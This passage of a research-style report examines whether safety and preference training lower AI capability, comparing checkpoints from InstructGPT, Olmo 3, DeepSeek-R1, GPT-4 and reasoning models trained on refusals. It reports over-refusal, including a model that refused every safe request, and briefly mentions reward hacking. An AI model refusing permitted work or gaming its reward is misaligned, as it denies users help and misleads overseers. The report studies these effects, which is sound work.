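Here r is the helpful-only reward model's score, most of the φ terms are these probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that good answers to a prompt score higher than bad ones. For example, if a refusal has a weight of −3 on safe requests and the second model assigns a 90% probability that an answer is a refusal, the answer loses 2.7 points.

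The next table gives percentages for the largest models, which were about the size of GPT-4. The first two rows come from human evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each answer. GPQA consists of very difficult science questions.

| | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests not refused | 98.1 | 84.7 | 97.0 |
| Answers without disallowed content | 93.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
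| MMLU | 75.9 | 75.6 | 74.4 |
| LAMBADA | 90.9 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| GPQA | 38.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 |

Safety training made little difference to the benchmark scores, so the comparison shows no clear tax or bonus. The largest loss, 1.5 points on MMLU, is within the margin of error, but the result is also consistent with a true loss of almost 4 points.

The tax appears in the first row. The model trained with human safety data refused safe requests over 13 percentage points more often than the helpful-only model. These requests included questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Many users would have noticed the difference, which none of the four benchmarks would have revealed.

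How much a model over-refuses depends heavily on the data. In the researchers' first attempt with human safety data, the model refused every safe request in the test and earned a perfect safety score. The reward model had seen too few low-rated refusals of safe requests. Rule-based rewards reduced the tax to about one point, but the resulting model was slightly less safe than the one trained with human data.

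Mu and colleagues also found some evidence that helpfulness and safety overlap. PPO on helpful-only data made the model safer than helpful-only SFT had, perhaps because the data encouraged politeness. But the overlap is limited. On unsafe requests from real chatbot conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in about 31% of answers from the helpful-only model, 4% from the model trained with rule-based rewards and under 1% from the model trained with human safety data.

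### Safety training in reasoning models

Researchers have since looked for a similar tax in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tried the SafeChain dataset, which includes long reasoning before each refusal, and the DirectRefusal dataset, which has the same short reasoning every time. Accuracy is the average on GPQA and two mathematics tests, and the last column shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

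| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

The comparison isolates the effect of safety training, although the starting model was built on a chat model and so isn't strictly helpful-only. The tax is 7.09 points with SafeChain and 30.91 with DirectRefusal, which left the model less accurate than before it was trained to reason.

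The experiment by Huang and colleagues can't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, though they say it seems to be. The safety stage contained no ordinary questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for continuing to reason at length. Five passes through DirectRefusal may have trained the model to reason briefly about everything. If so, a suitable prompt or a little retraining might restore the accuracy, but the researchers didn't test either. OpenAI found no such loss in its helpful-only comparison, in which safety data was a small part of the mix.

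A loss in accuracy doesn't always come with a gain in safety, either. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, by about 8 points, while the model's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported removing the alignment tax in reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The paper defines the tax as the loss in reasoning score relative to the same model before safety training and counts any gain as zero, so an alignment bonus can't exist under this definition.

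When a method trains on safety and reasoning problems together, the measured alignment tax depends on the baseline. For example, a model might score 60 before training and 63 afterwards, but 66 if trained on the reasoning problems alone. There is then no tax relative to the original model, but a 3-point tax relative to reasoning-only training.

The researchers use the second kind of comparison for individual training steps. For a small step, the tax is approximately

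−η (g_s · g_r)

where η is the learning rate, g_s is the safety gradient and g_r is the reasoning gradient. A positive dot product means that the safety update also helps reasoning, which amounts to a small bonus. If the product is negative, the method uses gradient projection to remove the conflict, which again protects reasoning only when the steps are small. Whether the finished model matches one trained on reasoning alone is a separate question.

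Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 discusses a helpful-only version of the model in a test of whether AI agents can run influence campaigns. Anthropic could directly measure any loss of usefulness from harmlessness training by comparing this version with the harmlessness-trained one on ordinary tasks and safe requests.

### Useful AI and safe AI

A third commenter on the LessWrong post argued that even if safety training made models more useful than a helpful-only version, that wouldn't mean safe AI had become easier to build than dangerous AI. Alignment work can make today's models more useful even if a powerful future AI is still harder to build safely.

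For example, suppose that dangerous AI of a given power is ten years away and a safe version is twelve. Then a new alignment technique improves products and speeds up all AI research, so the dangerous version is six years away and the safe one nine. Every benchmark might show a bonus, but the gap between the dangerous and safe versions has grown from two years to three.

The post's writers accepted the distinction. They replied that they welcome capability gains from alignment research only when the technique makes the safer way of building AI the more competitive one. Whether RLHF does this for much more powerful systems is unknown, and measurements on current models can't settle it.

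Another commenter thought RLHF might make matters worse, because it trains away the failures that people can recognise and hides the rest. The commenter also noted that the same method can train a model to detect spam or to write it, and that training it to write spam is easier. The writers agreed that RLHF can hide problems, but replied that current models would be more dangerous without it, since many would give instructions for making anthrax or building a bomb to anyone who asked.

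One commenter argued that alignment carries a tax even when it improves the model, if the company could have gained more capability by spending its alignment budget on something else. The writers answered that alignment may sometimes be the cheapest way to gain a particular capability. The InstructGPT results support them, at least for customers' preferences. RLHF improved the ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did, and it used a small fraction of the compute needed to train GPT-3.

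Some later research makes a more modest case for adoption, one that doesn't depend on alignment improving a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to pretraining data to make a model better aligned. The researchers report a marginal effect on general capabilities, which they hope to fix with minor changes. Like OpenAI with InstructGPT, they want a low tax so that developers will adopt the technique, and they add that it fits easily into existing training.

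### Process supervision in mathematics

The LessWrong post also mentions OpenAI's work on process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) states that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax". The paper uses the term for a different comparison from the ones OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2022.

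"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a base GPT-4 model, fine-tuned on mathematical text, to generate many solutions to each problem. People then labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model learned to predict these labels, while an outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct.

The process model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.38, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. For each problem, the researchers checked the final answer of the highest-scoring solution.

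The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. Its lead over the outcome model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process model reached 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. Picking the most common answer, without any reward model, gave 61.3%.

The two training sets differed in size and in how the researchers had chosen the solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained all the reward models on the same solutions and varied only the type of feedback. The large process model, rather than people, labeled the steps. Process supervision again produced the best results.

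On the exam questions, the alignment tax as this report defines it is 63.8 − 72.9 = −9.1 points, with outcome supervision as the baseline. But both reward models judged solutions from the same generator, which the researchers deliberately didn't train with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that one kind of feedback selects correct solutions better than another, not that alignment made a model more capable. The feedback was also about whether each step was correct rather than which answer people preferred.

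*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) classifies process supervision as a way to enhance a model's capabilities after training, and estimates the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. That classification seems a better description of what the experiment measured.

The case for calling process supervision an alignment technique is mostly theoretical. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps that people approve of makes a model's reasoning easier to interpret and gives it less chance to score well by bad methods. Both benefits are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, likewise wrote that the results concern capabilities and connect to safety only by analogy.

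The advantage of process supervision over outcome supervision may also depend on the amount of feedback. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two methods gave similar final accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between that result and theirs to scale, since a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision in their own experiments. Accuracy comparisons also leave out the development cost of collecting 800,000 step labels from people.

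In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and said it didn't know how broadly the results would generalize. The LessWrong post cites OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, released in 2024, as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety. One commenter replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 used process supervision.

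## Benchmark scores before and after tuning in later models

Some developers now publish scores for several checkpoints of one model, which are versions saved at different points in training. Comparing these scores shows the effect of preference tuning on newer models more directly than comparing models from different companies. In Olmo 3, the most detailed recent example, the preference stage mostly raised scores but slightly lowered those for following exact instructions. Most of these reports no longer include the tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell the most.

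### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

To test whether RLHF had changed GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT for American law school admissions and Advanced Placement (AP) tests for high school students. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model. OpenAI concluded that post-training (all training after pretraining) hadn't substantially altered the model's capability.

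Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. AP Chemistry rose by 13.4 points and AP Microeconomics fell by 13.3, but those changes represent only eight of 60 questions and four of 30. The average gives every exam the same weight, although a medical self-assessment has 1,080 questions and one of the mathematics contests has 25. If every question counts equally, the average gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of about 0.2. Both figures are too small to distinguish from zero, so OpenAI's conclusion holds for these exams.

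OpenAI's prompts for GPT-4 contained solved questions with explanations, which help a base model. In 2022, Anthropic had also found that its large models did about as well after RLHF as before when the prompts included solved examples. OpenAI didn't compare the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on written answers, because its way of posing those questions probably favoured a model that follows instructions. It also ran DROP only on the base model, which scored 80.9 with three solved examples, so the report doesn't show whether GPT-4's DROP score fell after tuning, as InstructGPT's did.

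Post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Testers check this by grouping answers by confidence and calculating each group's accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's average confidence was 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

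OpenAI tested calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. Accuracy scores don't measure this loss, because they depend only on which option the model picks. The loss matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

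### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for each stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the models, also published the data, code and checkpoints. It had also reported scores by stage for the previous generation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. All four models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, a program checks whether math answers are right, code passes its tests, and text meets the stated constraints. A language model scores the chat answers, which no program can check.

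The preference stage hardly involves human preferences. For the Think models, the preferred answer to each of 200,000 prompts came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. About 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets. Training for the Instruct models also used pairs judged by a language model and data chosen to encourage short answers. The stage uses a preference-tuning method largely to improve reasoning.

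The next table gives scores for the 32B Think model. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and PopQA contains factual questions. IFBench resembles IFEval but uses constraints absent from the model's training. The AlpacaEval figure is a win rate adjusted for answer length.

| 32B Think | SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
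| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Excluding AlpacaEval and safety, 12 of the 15 scores rose after DPO at 32B and 9 of the 15 rose at 7B. Scores on IFEval and IFBench fell at both sizes. The 7B model also lost two points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but gained five on each of two AIME exams.

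These losses are small but probably not all noise. Ettinger and colleagues tested 14 models three times each, and the typical standard deviation was 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. The 7B scores are averages of three runs, so random variation in testing is unlikely to explain a two-point drop. The 32B model's loss on IFEval is less certain, because it is 3.3 points in one of the paper's tables and 1.4 in another. The standard deviations don't include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

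Instruction following improved over post-training as a whole, as the paper says, but in the Think models DPO lowered it before reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. Bad examples are an unlikely cause of the drop, since Qwen3 32B, which generated the preferred answers, scores 87.4 on IFEval, compared with 62.3 for the model that generated the rejected ones.

The Instruct models gained much more from the preference stage:

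| Instruct | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
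| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety tests | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

During DPO, the 32B model became more capable overall but slightly less safe. The only capability score that fell was IFEval, which dropped 0.4 points. The safety score dropped 3.2 points.

PopQA shows why the stages need separate scores. DPO raised the score by about four or five points in all four models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 1.0 to 6.6 points in each. Comparing only the SFT and final versions of the 7B Instruct model would show a tax of 2.4 points on factual recall, which might be wrongly blamed on DPO. The scoring rule may explain part of these changes, because it appears to accept any answer that contains the reference, which gives longer answers more chances to match.

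Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of preference data, then chose among the resulting checkpoints partly by their scores on these same benchmarks. This probably makes the gains look a little larger than they are. OpenAI chose its final PPO models for InstructGPT by human ratings and ignored benchmarks. Part of the difference between 2022 and 2025 may be because developers now check benchmark scores and can discard training runs that lower them.

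These scores also leave out any loss during supervised fine-tuning, because the tables start with the SFT models. For InstructGPT on DROP, most of the loss occurred during that stage.

### What the preference pairs add

Two experiments on the 7B Think model separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the data. In the first, Ettinger and colleagues took an SFT model from earlier in development and trained it further on Qwen3 32B's answers, once using them as examples to imitate and once as the preferred answers in DPO pairs.

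| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Imitating the answers with SFT lowered all ten scores, by an average of 5.8 points. Using them in DPO raised scores by an average of 2.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the answers were worse than the data the model had already learned from, so copying them no longer helped. DPO instead trains on the difference between two answers. Suppose that both Qwen models open with the same clumsy phrase. SFT teaches the phrase, whereas in DPO it occurs in both answers and largely cancels out, leaving mostly the better reasoning of the larger model.

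The other experiment tested whether the benefit of DPO survives reinforcement learning. These are averages over the same ten benchmarks, from a single run of each test:

| | Without RL | After 1,000 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so most of the gain remained. The loss on IFEval shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5. A final model can therefore show almost no alignment tax even when there was a clear one at the previous training stage.

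Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether DPO taught the model anything or only made existing abilities easier to elicit. They gave the SFT and DPO models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem. If DPO only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, the SFT model should catch up given enough attempts. It didn't, and they conclude that DPO widened the range of problems the model can solve. The gap might still close with more than 32 attempts, so elicitation could account for some of the gain.

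### Why comparing the base and final models is not enough

Much of the post-training of recent models does not involve preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning on only mathematics, code and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. If preference tuning had then lowered that score by ten points, comparing the base and final models would still have shown a large gain.

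DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Ettinger and colleagues used a variant of it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average. In the Olmo variant,

advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and become more probable, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 and become less probable. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't change the model. Such ties are rare when a reward model scores the answers.

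DeepSeek found that long training on preference rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. It therefore kept those rewards for the end of its main model, DeepSeek-R1:

| Stage | Starting model | What the training rewards or imitates |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Previous stage | Correct answers, and reasoning in a single language |
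| SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others |
| Reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | Previous stage | Mainly correct answers |
| Reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | Same run | Also helpfulness and safety, as scored by reward models |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out the restart shown in the third row. This restart means the third stage didn't build on the second stage's weights, so a drop in score between the two wouldn't show that the model had forgotten anything. The best estimate of the effect of training on preferences would come from comparing the model at steps 1,300 and 1,700, though those last 400 steps also reward correct reasoning.

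DeepSeek isolated one small alignment tax. Its models tended to mix languages in their reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. Tests with and without this reward showed that it slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the resulting reasoning easier to read.

The effect of preference tuning is just as hard to isolate in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that trains instruction following, output formats, tool use and answering from retrieved documents, along with alignment to human preferences. The rewards come from fixed rules, a model that compares the answer with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The change in benchmark scores across this stage would therefore reflect the combined effect of all this training.

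The length of a model's reasoning can change its scores even when its weights stay the same. Users can switch Qwen3's chain of thought on or off, and Qwen3-32B scores as follows in the two modes:

| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.0 | 81.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 29.2 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 54.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 85.7 | 90.9 |
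| IFEval | 83.2 | 85.0 |

The modes also differ slightly in their sampling settings, but this can hardly explain a 50-point gap on AIME. Training that makes a model reason for longer or shorter can therefore look like a large gain or loss in ability.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) tests this possibility on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning with thinking switched off. Accuracy rose, but the answers also became longer and more like those the original model gives with thinking switched on. Strengthening the change brought accuracy close to that of the original thinking mode but never above it. When the researchers reset a small part of the 8B model's internal activity, the part associated with thinking, to its original values, most of the gain disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from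 an ability the model already had.

Developers sometimes change the limit on answer length between checkpoints. *Limite 1B* (2026) gives benchmark scores for six points in post-training, including one after DPO. In its main table, the DPO model could use up to 61,440 tokens per answer, and the final model could use about twice as many (126,976). An appendix gives results at both limits, which allow a fairer comparison of the stages.

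Base models have changed too. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining. Comparing a tuned model with such a base model leaves out any gains or losses that this material had already caused.

### Refusal training in reasoning models

General preference tuning and training a model to refuse harmful requests can affect capability very differently. Safety prompts made up about 6% of the preference data for Olmo 3's Think models, whereas in the "Safety Tax" experiments, Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models only on harmful requests and refusals, and accuracy fell sharply. Their results on two further models show that the size of the loss depends strongly on how well the data matches the model.

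All three models below started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and were trained to reason on different data. The SafeChain dataset has long reasoning before each refusal, while DirectRefusal has short, fixed reasoning. Huang and colleagues used an automatic judge to measure the harmfulness of the models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO32B |
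|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA before safety training | 58.59 | 55.56 | 49.49 |
| GPQA after SafeChain | 51.52 | 54.55 | 41.41 |
| GPQA after DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 40.40 | 34.85 |
| Harmful answers before (%) | 60.4 | 50.7 | 29.5 |
| Harmful answers after SafeChain (%) | 30.8 | 42.1 | 30.5 |
| Harmful answers after DirectRefusal (%) | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.2 |

After tuning on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, while s1.1 lost 7 and LIMO lost 8. SafeChain's answers came from another model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar data does less damage. That fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when training keeps them close to their original behaviour. But SafeChain also made the DeepSeek model only slightly safer, so the loss may be small because the tuning had little effect on the model overall.

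The losses from SafeChain are less certain than those from DirectRefusal. These GPQA scores are consistent with a 198-question test, on which a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On s1.1, SafeChain also lowered the AIME 2024 score from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems out of 30, and the score on a 500-question mathematics test from 91.6% to 87.4%. Scores fell on all three tests, so the loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain. DirectRefusal lowered the mathematics score to 48.8%, a drop far too large to be explained by sampling error.

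SafeChain had reported the opposite, that its data made reasoning models safer and improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this, but they used only a sample of plain harmful requests from the dataset and did not test the original recipe.

Later researchers mostly accepted that a tax exists and tried to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. So short reasoning alone doesn't explain why DirectRefusal did so much harm. Its reasoning was also identical in every example, which may have mattered more than its length.

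*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, so the definition assumes that the loss always occurs. That assumption fits poorly with OpenAI's 2024 comparison with a helpful-only model, in which safety training made no clear difference to scores on four capability benchmarks.

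The strongest challenge to the idea that the tax is unavoidable is *SAVeR²*, a method designed to make reasoning models safer without reducing their general capability. Researchers first fine-tune the model briefly to reason about safety, then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass several automatic checks. In that last step the model learns from its own answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' models learned to copy refusals that others had written.

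*SAVeR²* changes the data, the algorithm and the rewards together, so even complete success wouldn't show which of them caused the earlier loss. It would suggest that the "Safety Tax" result came from a crude training recipe. Olmo 3's results suggest the same. Longer reinforcement learning raised the 32B Think model's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, and its AIME 2025 score rose by 5.6 points in the same run. The training data had no separate safety category, so refusal training probably didn't cause the safety gain.

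### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI reported training a model for good character, not just for refusals. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote artificial but realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one kind of scenario, a model has to admit uncertainty about a scientific conclusion instead of overstating it. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning data.

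The baseline in this study is better than most for measuring the alignment tax. It started from the same model as the version trained on the trait data and used the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning, but without that data. Any gain or loss in mathematics or coding relative to the baseline would therefore be due to the trait data or to random variation between runs.

OpenAI's account of the study gives no such scores, and none of its reported results concern mathematics, coding or reading comprehension. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, which cover deception, honesty, cheating on tasks, harmful advice and similar behaviour. The trait data replaced some ordinary training data, so a small loss in other skills is possible. A gain is also possible if habits such as checking its claims help the model with other problems.

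The health evaluations come closest to measuring capability. Some use scoring guides that doctors wrote, and others test for confident medical errors, so a high score requires medical knowledge as well as good behaviour. The model improved on them even when Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. Training on health conversations alone also improved honesty and reduced cheating in other fields. These results suggest that the traits carry over to new subjects, but a model can score higher by answering medical questions more carefully, without any new medical knowledge.

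The researchers also checked whether the training had made the model harder to direct. Prompts designed to bring out harmful behaviour affected it less than they affected the baseline, while prompts asking for helpful health answers improved both models about equally. The trait-trained model also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a comparison model with no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of that protection.

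### The free-form tests that remain

InstructGPT's largest losses were on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. Among the more recent reports that cover ordinary chat and reasoning models, only DeepSeek's include any of these, and they include only DROP. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a token F1 of 91.6 for the chat model with three solved examples in the prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 92.2. The 175B InstructGPT model trained with plain PPO scored 27.78 with four solved passages. A modern chat model can evidently write answers short enough to score very well on token F1.

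A high score doesn't rule out an alignment tax. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model but were trained differently after that, so the 0.6-point difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning.

The tests for Qwen3's finished models and the chat tests for Olmo 3 concentrate on mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions. Neither suite includes DROP, SQuAD, translation or summarization. Qwen3's developers did test many languages, but with questions and instructions in each language, which a model can handle without translating. Olmo 3's testers remove the chain of thought and extract the final answer from most responses before scoring, so extra words around a correct answer usually don't lower the score. This is fairer to models that give wordy answers, but it also hides the changes in wording that may have caused much of InstructGPT's loss.

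Ettinger and colleagues say they removed benchmarks that were noisy or that were saturated, with good models already scoring close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark is of little use for ranking new models, but it can still show damage from preference tuning. If a model's score falls from 95 to 85 after tuning, the loss is as visible as it would be on a harder test.

It remains unknown whether current preference tuning makes models worse at translation, summarization or giving short answers from a supplied text. Anyone could test this without training a model, by downloading Olmo 3's base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints and running the old tests on each. This wouldn't repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly, because Olmo 3's preference data for the Think models includes almost 20,000 prompts from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT's PPO models on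 customers' prompts.
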